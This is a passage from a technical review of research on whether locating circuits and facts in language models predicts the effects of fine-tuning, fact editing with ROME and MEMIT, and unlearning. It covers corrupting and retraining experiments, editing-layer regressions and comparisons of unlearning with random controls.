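After training on Name Moving, the model still ranked "Mary" first in a sentence about John and Mary, but with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth", who wasn't mentioned. The name movers had stopped copying, which Chhabra and colleagues traced to the S-inhibition heads. These heads now turned attention away from both names instead of only the repeated one. In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, they reported that induction heads and previous-token heads, which come earlier in the circuit, worked as before.

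After training on Subject Duplication, the name movers copied the repeated name instead. The negative name movers also reversed and suppressed the repeated name, so the two groups still opposed each other. Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference. At least one head outside the original circuit, head 11 in layer 8, also became a name mover for the wrong name.

To check whether the damage was confined to the circuit, Chhabra and colleagues copied each head's attention pattern from the corrupted model into the original one. With a few exceptions, the heads with the largest effects were in the circuit. This supports the claim about where fine-tuning changes a model more directly than anything in the entity-tracking work does. As in that work, though, patching across models doesn't show which weights changed.

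The Duplication dataset is the most informative of the three for forecasting the effect of training. Chhabra and colleagues knew which heads detect repeated names, wrote data to disrupt those heads, and saw no effect. In the workshop version, they suggest that corruption on this task works through the name movers, which this dataset leaves alone. Another possible reason is that the altered sentences contain no repeated name before the answer, so the heads that detect repetition would be mostly inactive and training would change them little. Both explanations came after the result. Knowing the circuit helped the researchers choose which heads to target, but not predict which dataset would change them.

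### How much of the old circuit came back?

Finally, Chhabra and colleagues retrained the corrupted models on the correct sentences. They report results for models retrained for as many epochs as they had been corrupted, three for Name Moving and five for Subject Duplication. Performance returned, and head 9 in layer 9 again copied the right name, more strongly than in the original model. The backup name movers also recovered. Chhabra and colleagues borrow the term neuroplasticity for this return of a lost mechanism.

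The circuits found after retraining had a faithfulness of 95% and 96%, but a circuit made of entirely different heads could score just as high, so these figures don't show how many of the original heads returned. Chhabra and colleagues describe the recovered circuit as similar to the original and mark the new heads in blue in their diagrams, but they don't report how many original heads the recovered circuits contain. They also don't report running the original circuit inside the retrained models, although they did this after ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence that the original heads returned therefore consists of the diagrams and the close study of individual heads.

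A second task shows more clearly how a component can leave a circuit and return. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17" with a later year. Chhabra and colleagues scored the model on this task by subtracting the probability of earlier years from the probability of later ones. Three epochs of training on impossible dates, such as a war from 1713 to 1712, brought the score to −97%. Most attention heads dropped out of the circuit, including head 1 in layer 9, and the MLP layers that had favoured later years now favoured earlier ones. After three epochs of retraining on correct dates, the score was 94%. Head 1 in layer 9 was back in the circuit with its old attention pattern, and the MLP in layer 9 again favoured later years.

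### Wrappers: a small change on top of an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested the idea that fine-tuning hides skills more often than it removes them. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they used models whose skills they had chosen. They made some with Tracr, which compiles a short hand-written program into transformer weights, so the mechanism is known exactly. They trained others from scratch on strings generated by a synthetic grammar, a set of rules applied at random, so these models had to learn their skills, as ordinary language models do.

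In the main experiment a model learned to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string, and Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could then get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one:

new output = g(f(x)), where f(x) is the number of a's and g adds 1

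Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. A wrapped model fails on strings without this regularity, which exposes the shortcut.

Jain and colleagues found several signs of wrappers. When "b" had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and damaged the new skill. Probes could usually still recover the number of a's from the model's intermediate activations. In the compiled model, the attention heads kept attending to "a" after fine-tuning, unless the learning rate was higher and the data lacked the regularity.

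When fine-tuning adds a wrapper, the old mechanism can persist while the change happens elsewhere. In the counting task, the old mechanism survived, and a few neurons accounted for much of the new behaviour. Jain and colleagues found those neurons by pruning the fine-tuned model. Studying the original model would have identified the parts that count "a", but there is no reason to think it would also have identified the neurons that later added one to the count. In the name task, by contrast, training reversed the located heads themselves. Training can therefore reuse old mechanisms whether the changes occur inside the located components or next to them.

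### How quickly did the lost skill return?

Jain and colleagues also trained the models to count "a" again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps of learning to count "b", a model that had often counted "b" in pretraining could count "a" again within 100 to 1,000 steps. When counting "b" had been rare in pretraining, recovery took about 3,000 steps. For comparison, a model pretrained to count "b" took about 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and learned it only at the higher learning rate.

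Without this comparison, fast relearning could simply mean that the task is easy to learn. Chhabra and colleagues report no such baseline. The comparison also weakens the strongest version of the wrapper claim. Jain and colleagues write in their abstract that the skill revives after only a few gradient steps, but where "b" had been rare, having the old skill reduced the number of steps needed by about a third.

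They repeated the test on small models that write children's stories, fine-tuning them first to avoid plot twists and then to use twists again. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model. The fine-tuned model in the first row is the best comparison because it started with the same rate of twists as a model that had never seen any in pretraining.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
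|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with twists, then fine-tuned to avoid them | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Pretrained without twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The two models behaved alike at the start, although probes of one model's activations still detected the twist feature. That model regained twists much faster, but its advantage had disappeared by 3,000 steps. Two other fine-tuning methods left twists in 31% to 69% of the stories, so the apparent "revival" after those methods began with the behaviour still present.

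### Recent evidence on how long the old mechanism lasts

Newer work supports the idea of reuse in larger models. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares fine-tuned versions of the same base model, using models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 families. For each ability, it selects the 1% of channels (single entries in the activation vectors) whose activations differ most from the base model's. The selections overlap clearly across versions, which suggests that different training runs adjust much the same channels.

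*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) provides behavioural evidence that the name experiment lacks. It describes training LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images and text, on five tasks in sequence. With methods that caused heavy forgetting, performance on held-out skills fell after a counting task and rebounded after training on bird species. Chhabra and colleagues retrained their model on the task it had lost, so its recovery could include learning the task afresh. The held-out skills in LLaVA-OneVision improved without direct practice, which is harder to explain unless much of the ability had survived.

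But the old mechanism doesn't stay intact forever. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a grammar with some rules deleted, then retrained it on the full grammar from successive checkpoints. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the more steps the model needed to relearn the deleted rules, at every level of the grammar. The loss on those rules also kept rising over the same period.

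*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) proposes a mechanism for part of this. In its minimal model, learning new facts shifts the hidden states (the internal activations) of all the old facts in a common direction, and recall collapses. Restoring the average hidden state to its old value brings back some recall. But each old fact's hidden state also drifts towards the answers of the new facts it most resembles, and correcting the average can't undo that drift. The correction therefore helps less as fine-tuning goes on, and it barely helps with old facts that share their answers with the new ones.

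How a model first learned a skill also affects how long the skill lasts. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained with two different recipes can perform equally well on a skill and then diverge substantially under later fine-tuning. This fits the counting experiment, where how often "b" appeared in pretraining changed the speed of recovery. A circuit diagram doesn't show that history, though the weights must contain some trace of it.

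A skill does not always return to the same place, either. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons that responded most to place names in DistilBERT, a small language model, and then retrained the model. The concept came back, and earlier layers represented it more strongly than before, though the most responsive neurons were still in later layers. Pruning had removed the old neurons, whereas corrupted training keeps every head and only changes its weights.

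### What a return to the same heads can show

Training a behaviour away and back again gives better evidence than a single comparison that the data changes what a head does. The head changes when the model is trained on wrong sentences and changes back when it is trained on right ones, which random variation in the circuit search would be unlikely to produce. The reversal also suggests that the old solution remains close in weight space, so that a small change to the weights is enough to restore it. Chhabra and colleagues used a low learning rate and few epochs, so the model probably never moved far, but they don't report the distance between the weights.

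A return to the old components is much weaker evidence about whether localization could have predicted the damage. The invented four-weight model from the introduction, with output p·q + r·s, shows why. It starts with p = q = 1, r = 0 and s = 3. Suppose we train all four weights in very small steps until the output is −5, then train them again until it returns to 1.

| Stage | p·q contributes | r·s contributes | Output |
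|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After training to −5 | 0.36 | −5.36 | −5 |
| After training back to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this model the same error drives every weight, so training back retraces the path exactly. Ablation shows p·q carrying the whole behaviour at both the start and the end, yet r·s accounted for 5.36 of the 6-point fall. A researcher who looked only at those two stages would see the behaviour return entirely to p·q, the located branch, and could easily conclude that the damage had happened there. Chhabra and colleagues avoid this mistake by also examining the corrupted model, but that evidence, too, is available only after the training.

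Real networks have far more ways to produce the same output, and the closest tests so far used small ones. GPT-2 small completed templated sentences with a single name or year, and the counting models could do only a handful of tasks. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study training itself, notes that a circuit found in GPT-2 small may not exist in the next size up, or in a copy trained from a different random initialization. Jain and colleagues limited their claims to learning rates well below those of pretraining, and the higher of their two rates sometimes erased the information that the probes could detect.

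Damage can also be more widespread in a larger model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* examines Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT on science questions and finds that heads from the base circuit are missing across all 36 layers, with more missing in the middle and later layers. The study has no retraining stage, so it doesn't show whether those heads would come back.

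## Editing facts: does causal tracing say which layer to change?

Unlike comparisons of circuits before and after training, editing experiments test whether localization helps a researcher choose which weights to change. The researcher locates a fact in a model, changes the weights in one layer, and checks whether the model's answer changes. If localization helps, the edit should work best in the layer where the fact was located.

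### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the denoising test that Zhang, Xie and Zhang later used to compare layers before and after training. To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues add noise to the subject's name. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues), the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The tracing effect at a given token and layer is how much the probability rises when the clean activation is restored there. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. For MLP layers, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once because this produces a larger effect.

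Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The peak effect at that token was 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well. If that is right, tracing can identify a region but can't help much in choosing the best layer to edit within it.

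### Three ways to write a new fact into an MLP layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same paper, treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a lookup table. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector Wk that holds facts about the subject comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes k by averaging the layer's activations over several texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches by gradient descent for an output vector v that makes the whole model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model says the Space Needle is. Finally it changes the matrix:

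W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes how the layer's inputs usually vary together. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. For any other input k′, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, so it barely changes for subjects whose inputs overlap little with k. If C is the identity matrix and k = (1, 0), the output for the input (0.1, 1) changes a tenth as much as the output for k.

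MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. MEMIT computes the hidden state that layer 8 would need to produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

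The simplest method is to fine-tune one layer on the new sentence and freeze everything else. A constrained version also limits how much any weight can change.

### Edit success in the traced layer

Causal tracing motivated ROME's design, and ROME works well, so each seemed to support the other. Hase and colleagues checked whether this connection between tracing and editing holds for individual facts. They used CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true fact with a false one to insert, and selected 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing often placed these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

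They edited each fact at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. The measure of success was the rewrite score, the share of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 0.99. The tracing effect is the share of the probability removed by the noise that comes back when five neighbouring layers are restored, measured at the token where the effect is largest.

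At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. R² is the share of the variation in the score that a regression accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
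|---|---|
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Edited layer and tracing effect | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, then, the tracing effect accounts for another 0.1% of the variation.

The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except 28, the last one, so the regression must mostly be capturing the difference between that layer and the rest. Tracing could still have improved the prediction even though almost every edit succeeded, because the choice of layer left 5.3% of the variation unexplained. Tracing accounted for only about a fiftieth of that.

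Other checks gave the same result. For 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, adding the tracing effect raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

Some later users of ROME don't run causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at the layer a software library sets by default. For GPT-J, that default originally came from averaged tracing results, so tracing still influences the choice of layer, but no longer for each fact separately.

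### Changing the editing problem to resemble tracing

Because inserting a false fact is a different task from restoring a true one, Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems, some closer to what tracing measures. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the numbers are the increases in R² when the rewrite score is predicted from both the edited layer and the tracing effect, rather than from the layer alone.

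| Problem | Goal of the edit | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | answer "Sweden" | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tracing reversal | give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
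| Fact forcing | answer "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Fact forcing with fine-tuning is the only case in which a stronger trace clearly went with a more successful edit. It uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and has the same goal of recovering the true answer. The noisy input is the likely reason for the relationship, because changing only the target or the direction of the edit did not produce it. Even in this case, the layer alone explained 63.4% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2%. The exception also has little practical use, because there is no need to make a model answer questions about a subject it can't identify. Hase and colleagues advise ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer.

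The erasure result is more surprising because tracing added no more than 0.003, even though knowing where a fact is should help someone suppress it. Erasure here only means lowering the probability of one answer to one prompt, a much weaker aim than unlearning.

### Why an edit can work in another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose layers 5 to 9 write to the residual stream and together add 6 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit at layer 15 that adds 10 to the logit for "Paris" changes the answer, even though the old contribution to "Seattle" is still there. An edit at layer 3 can do the same if its effect is strong enough to survive what the later layers add.

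ROME's procedure makes overriding likely. It chooses v by its effect on the complete model's answer, so at each layer it searches for a vector that produces the new answer when inserted there. The new information only has to reach the end of the prompt, and later attention layers can carry it there. No attention follows an edit in the last layer, so a change at the subject's final token usually can't reach the answer. This would explain why layer 28 is the exception.

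Hase and colleagues admit that their hypothesis is incomplete. Randomly swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so later layers must depend on getting the right information from earlier ones. This makes it odd that an edit can be made at so many different layers.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to changing an MLP layer's activations along a single direction. Patching such a direction can strongly shift the model towards a false answer, but patching the layer's whole activation does not. Being able to change the answer through this direction therefore doesn't show that the layer normally supplies it. The paper predicts that such directions exist in all the MLP layers between two components that communicate a feature, so rank-one fact edits should be possible in those layers whether or not the layers recall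 the fact.

### Optimal edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch warn that a successful edit is little evidence for a localization. Their warning comes from a test of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true from false answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

These heads looked special under a simple edit that adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. The vector points from the average false answer towards the average true one. Editing the located heads made the model's answers more truthful and kept them informative, while editing 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference between located and random heads was statistically significant over 16 random draws (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

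But the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the vectors, so a head with a poor probe was also likely to get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Using pairs of true and false answers, they trained a LoRA update to raise the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, and let it directly change only the chosen heads' outputs. Editing the located heads this way worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the attention layers, but editing random heads often worked equally well.

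Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch trained edits at 24 random single heads. Five matched training across the whole model, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. Location still mattered, since most of the heads didn't match full training, but the probe scores didn't identify the ones that did.

Each edit wrote only through the chosen heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A random head could therefore have drawn on information about truthfulness from the other heads, so the experiment can't show that a random head is sufficient by itself. This doesn't support the original argument, though, because the located heads had the same advantage and still did no better.

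The located heads had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers rather than by judging what the model writes. These heads may have a special role in how the model rates answers. This is a narrower claim than the original edit seemed to support.

### Generalization and side effects

A good edit should work on its own prompt, work when someone rephrases the question, and leave similar subjects alone. Meng and colleagues measured all three in GPT-J, as percentages of test cases. The last column counts prompts about similar subjects for which the model prefers the true answer, which was 83.0% before any edit.

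| Editing method | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| The same, with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The rewrite scores in the first column are nearly the same across methods, although one method ruins most answers about similar subjects. The differences in side effects come from the method, not the location, but they show that edits with nearly equal rewrite scores can do very different amounts of damage. Localization might still help limit side effects even if it doesn't help an edit succeed.

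Some evidence suggests that causal tracing indicates, on average, which layer to change. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits generalized best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, which is roughly the location tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped identify the right token to edit.

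The defence is much weaker for individual facts. Hase and colleagues repeated their regressions with scores for rephrased prompts and for similar subjects. The edited layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in how well ROME's false facts carried over to rephrased prompts. Adding tracing raised this to 30.3%, leaving most of the variation unexplained. Across all the problems and methods, tracing added at most 2.7 percentage points for rephrased prompts and 2 for similar subjects. R² doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative, but when Hase and colleagues averaged the three scores for ROME, a stronger trace went with a somewhat worse edit at most layers.

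Changing one fact about a subject can distort the model's wider description of it, and edits in later layers generally caused less of this distortion. Edits in earlier layers scored better on the other measures, so the best layer depends on which kind of error matters most.

### Training different regions without tracing

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied how the choice of layers matters in ordinary gradient training. They put LoRA adapters in eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B (early, middle or late) or in all 32, and taught the model five kinds of material, including made-up facts, such as "Norvessa's capital is Lumo", and made-up words, such as "daxel" for a bird.

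They scored three outcomes separately. Acquisition is accuracy on direct and rephrased questions, and transfer is accuracy in new contexts. Containment, which they call boundedness, is accuracy on similar prompts where the learned answer would be wrong, such as "Is Norvessa's capital Merin?" The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

| Material | Layers trained | Acquisition | Transfer | Containment |
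|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | all | 89.6 | 82.0 | 33.3 |
| Facts | early | 32.4 | 20.4 | 37.6 |
| Facts | middle | 38.0 | 35.3 | 46.9 |
| Facts | late | 52.1 | 63.1 | 57.1 |
| Words | all | 99.7 | 84.9 | 39.7 |
| Words | early | 97.2 | 40.6 | 68.0 |
| Words | middle | 86.4 | 50.7 | 44.2 |
| Words | late | 76.3 | 55.0 | 33.7 |

The region matters a great deal, and the best one depends on both what the model is learning and which outcome is measured. Early layers were best for learning a word without overusing it, but worst for using it in new contexts. When the model learned rules of behaviour, such as asking for a missing email recipient, late layers were slightly better than middle ones for learning the action (93.1% against 88.0%), but middle layers were much better for withholding it when the rule didn't apply (85.8% against 64.2%).

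Late training transferred facts better than early training in all five model families tested, by 8 to 63 percentage points. But the profiles varied more with the model than with the kind of material, so a rule about regions drawn from one model may not apply to another. The materials were also synthetic, and each condition had only three runs.

Ramnauth and Scassellati chose the regions by depth alone and computed no tracing scores, so their results can't show whether tracing would have picked the better region. It might not have, since averaged tracing pointed to layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J for ROME's edits, while the adapters here taught facts best in late layers. The comparison is loose, because ROME overwrites a fact the model already knows by changing one MLP matrix, whereas these adapters taught other models facts about places that don't exist.

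The study also found that restricting training to one region can reduce acquisition. Training all 32 layers with rank-2 adapters uses about as much capacity as training eight layers with rank-8 adapters. On facts, training all layers reached 87.2% acquisition, while training only the late layers reached 50.9%. The late layers kept their advantage only in containment, where they scored 57.3% against 40.9%.

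### How closely does an edit resemble fine-tuning?

A ROME edit changes one matrix to insert one fact, and the researcher chooses that matrix beforehand. In ordinary fine-tuning, training on many examples changes many layers at once, and the gradient determines how the change is distributed. Edits can therefore test whether locating a fact helps researchers choose which layer to change, but not whether it predicts where fine-tuning will change the model. They also don't test whether it predicts the model's new behaviour, because the researcher specifies the new answer beforehand.

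Locating components also gave no guidance in experiments closer to fine-tuning, so the result is not specific to ROME's formula. In the main problem, Hase and colleagues also took up to 25 gradient steps on each fact, in one layer or in five, and tracing was no more useful than it was for ROME. Wang and Veitch did a small fine-tuning run, two epochs on 6,560 pairs of answers, and the heads they had located showed no advantage in what the model wrote.

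Scale is the largest remaining difference. A layer that can easily be edited to store one false fact may not be able to store thousands. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model got 96.7% of them right after editing with MEMIT. It got 21.0% right after ROME inserted the facts one after another, less than the 26.4% it scored without any editing. Many edits to the same weights can interfere with one another, so the choice of layers might matter more than it does for a single edit. Hase and colleagues edited one fact at a time and did not test whether tracing helps choose layers for many edits.

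## Removing knowledge by training located parameters

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep the rest. For example, a developer might want a model to stop giving out a private person's phone number without changing its other answers. Unlike an edit to a single fact, unlearning often covers hundreds of facts at once and has no replacement answer, so it is a more direct test of whether localization can guide fine-tuning.

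### Training with two opposing goals

The training data come in two parts. The forget set holds questions whose answers the model should lose, and the retain set holds material it should keep. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, minimize

L = λ₁·L_forget + λ₂·L_retain + λ₃·L_text

where L_retain and L_text are the ordinary losses on the retained facts and on general text, and the λs set the weight of each term. For unlearning, L_forget is −log(1 − P), with P for the probability of the unwanted answer. This is 2.3 when P is 0.9 and 0.1 when P is 0.1, so the pressure fades once the answer has become unlikely. Plain gradient ascent, which simply raises the ordinary loss on the forget set, keeps pushing and does more damage elsewhere.

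Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that the usual reason for restricting unlearning to located weights is to protect the model's general knowledge. Another reason, given in *SIMU* (2025), is that restricted training updates far fewer parameters.

The choice of weights could also affect whether unlearning removes the knowledge or only masks it. In the invented model with output p·q + r·s, p·q supplies the whole output of 1 at the start. Training p and q to bring the output to 0 reduces p·q to 0. Training r and s for the same purpose leaves p·q at 1 and makes r·s equal to −1, so a later change that returns r·s to 0 would restore the old output.

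Asking the model the original questions again can't distinguish removal from this kind of suppression. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue for examining the parameters as well as the behaviour. Other researchers ask for the same fact in a different format, or measure relearning by retraining the model briefly and checking whether the forgotten answers return.

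### Where a model looks up a fact

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways of locating a fact. Output tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, as causal tracing and attribution patching do. Fact-lookup localization searches for the layers where the model first attaches the fact to its subject. On their account, fairly early MLP layers add information such as an athlete's sport to the activations at the athlete's name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Output tracing tends to pick these later components because they act most directly on the answer. Training them might block one route to the answer while leaving the fact available through other routes.

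They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and selected the layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so they used path patching to find the components that write the answer, then used it again to find the MLP layers that feed into those components. Both procedures require manual analysis and leave out attention heads, although some heads after layer 2 affected how the models represented the sport.

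The parameter sets chosen by output tracing, by fact lookup and at random were the same size. Guo and colleagues also trained randomly chosen MLP layers, all the MLP layers, and the whole model. The random MLP layers are the most important control, because training any MLP layers might work better than training attention layers.

The table shows the results of trying to remove knowledge of every basketball player's sport. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and MMLU is the general-knowledge exam.

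| Components trained | Forgotten facts | Retained facts | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After training on the components from attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still chose it in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. That figure was 11.0% when the lookup layers were trained instead and 19.6% when the whole model was trained, so most of the improvement over attribution patching didn't require locating any components.

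The random set is a poor control because training it barely removed the facts. Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for the random set. The task also has a shortcut. "Basketball" is the right answer to every question about the facts to be forgotten and to none about the retained facts, so a model could do well by never choosing it. The 11% accuracy is well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, which is consistent with a model avoiding that answer.

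Their athlete-editing task removes the shortcut. They picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the model to give each a wrong sport. On multiple-choice questions, training the lookup layers beat the other localization methods by more than 40% at producing the new sport. On multiple-choice questions about CounterFact, it also beat every baseline, including training random MLP layers. This is better evidence for guidance than the basketball result, because the random layers match the lookup layers in size and component type.

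### What relearning adds to the result

To measure relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half, so correct answers had to come from knowledge that survived the edits or guessing. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

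That comparison shows that the components located by causal tracing were a poor choice. Those located by fact lookup may be no better than a random choice, because the paper's appendix describes the random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and whole model as "competitive" on the same test. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% of the facts after any method, so it couldn't distinguish the methods.

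Probing gave similar results. Probes on early layers still recovered the original sport almost every time after edits based on causal tracing, and least often after edits to the lookup layers. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training random MLP layers did about as well as training the lookup layers.

There is weaker evidence that output tracing fails because it targets extraction. Guo and colleagues trained masks that switched off about 6 million weights to edit CounterFact facts. The mask for causal tracing covered similar shares of the weights in the extraction MLP layers (0.15%) and the lookup layers (0.13%).

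### Unlearning when the location is known

Lee and colleagues worked with smaller units. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where the input determines each mᵢ and the value vectors vᵢ are rows of a weight matrix. Lee and colleagues assume that these vectors store facts, and ask whether it matters which of them unlearning changes.

Any method can make a model forget more by damaging it more, so they compared the methods over a range of forgetting. They blended the original and unlearned weights in 21 proportions and used extraction strength to measure forgetting and retention for each blend. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to complete the rest correctly, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. They summarized the trade-off as the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, where a higher area is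 better. They also took a forget-quality score at the point where the model had kept 95% of its general utility. Scores closer to zero are better.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both first trained on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each localization method chose 10% of the value vectors. Activations ranks the vectors by how strongly the model uses them. MemFlex selects vectors with large gradients on the forget set that point in a different direction from those on the retain set. WAGLE scores each weight by its estimated contribution to forgetting minus its likely harm to retention.

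| Vectors trained | Llama, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best on every measure. But the methods may simply have failed to find where the knowledge was, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the answer:

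1. Train all the weights on the retain set only.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random as the target region, and teach the model the forget set by updating only those vectors.
3. Unlearn the forget set by training either the target region or a different random 10%.

They repeated this with five random seeds, two models and four unlearning objectives. Three of the objectives lower the probability of the old answers, and the fourth scrambles the model's internal activations. Training the target region gave a better average than training a random one in 9 of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. The average areas never differed by more than 0.007, and every p-value was above 0.3. Five seeds are too few to rule out a small advantage, especially for forget quality, which varied a lot between runs. A smaller test on invented personal records gave areas of 0.482 for the target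 region and 0.473 for the random one.

Restoring the old values of the vectors in the target region would have given back exactly the model that had never seen the forget set. Training on the model's answers doesn't necessarily recover those values, because many other changes also suppress the answers. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each MLP layer to reproduce the outputs of the same layer in the model that had never seen the forget set. The random region could match those outputs about as well as the target region.

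They acknowledge that confining new knowledge to a tenth of the value vectors is artificial. They also didn't measure relearning, so training the random region may have only suppressed answers that training the target region would have removed.

### LACUNA: choosing the location before the model sees the data

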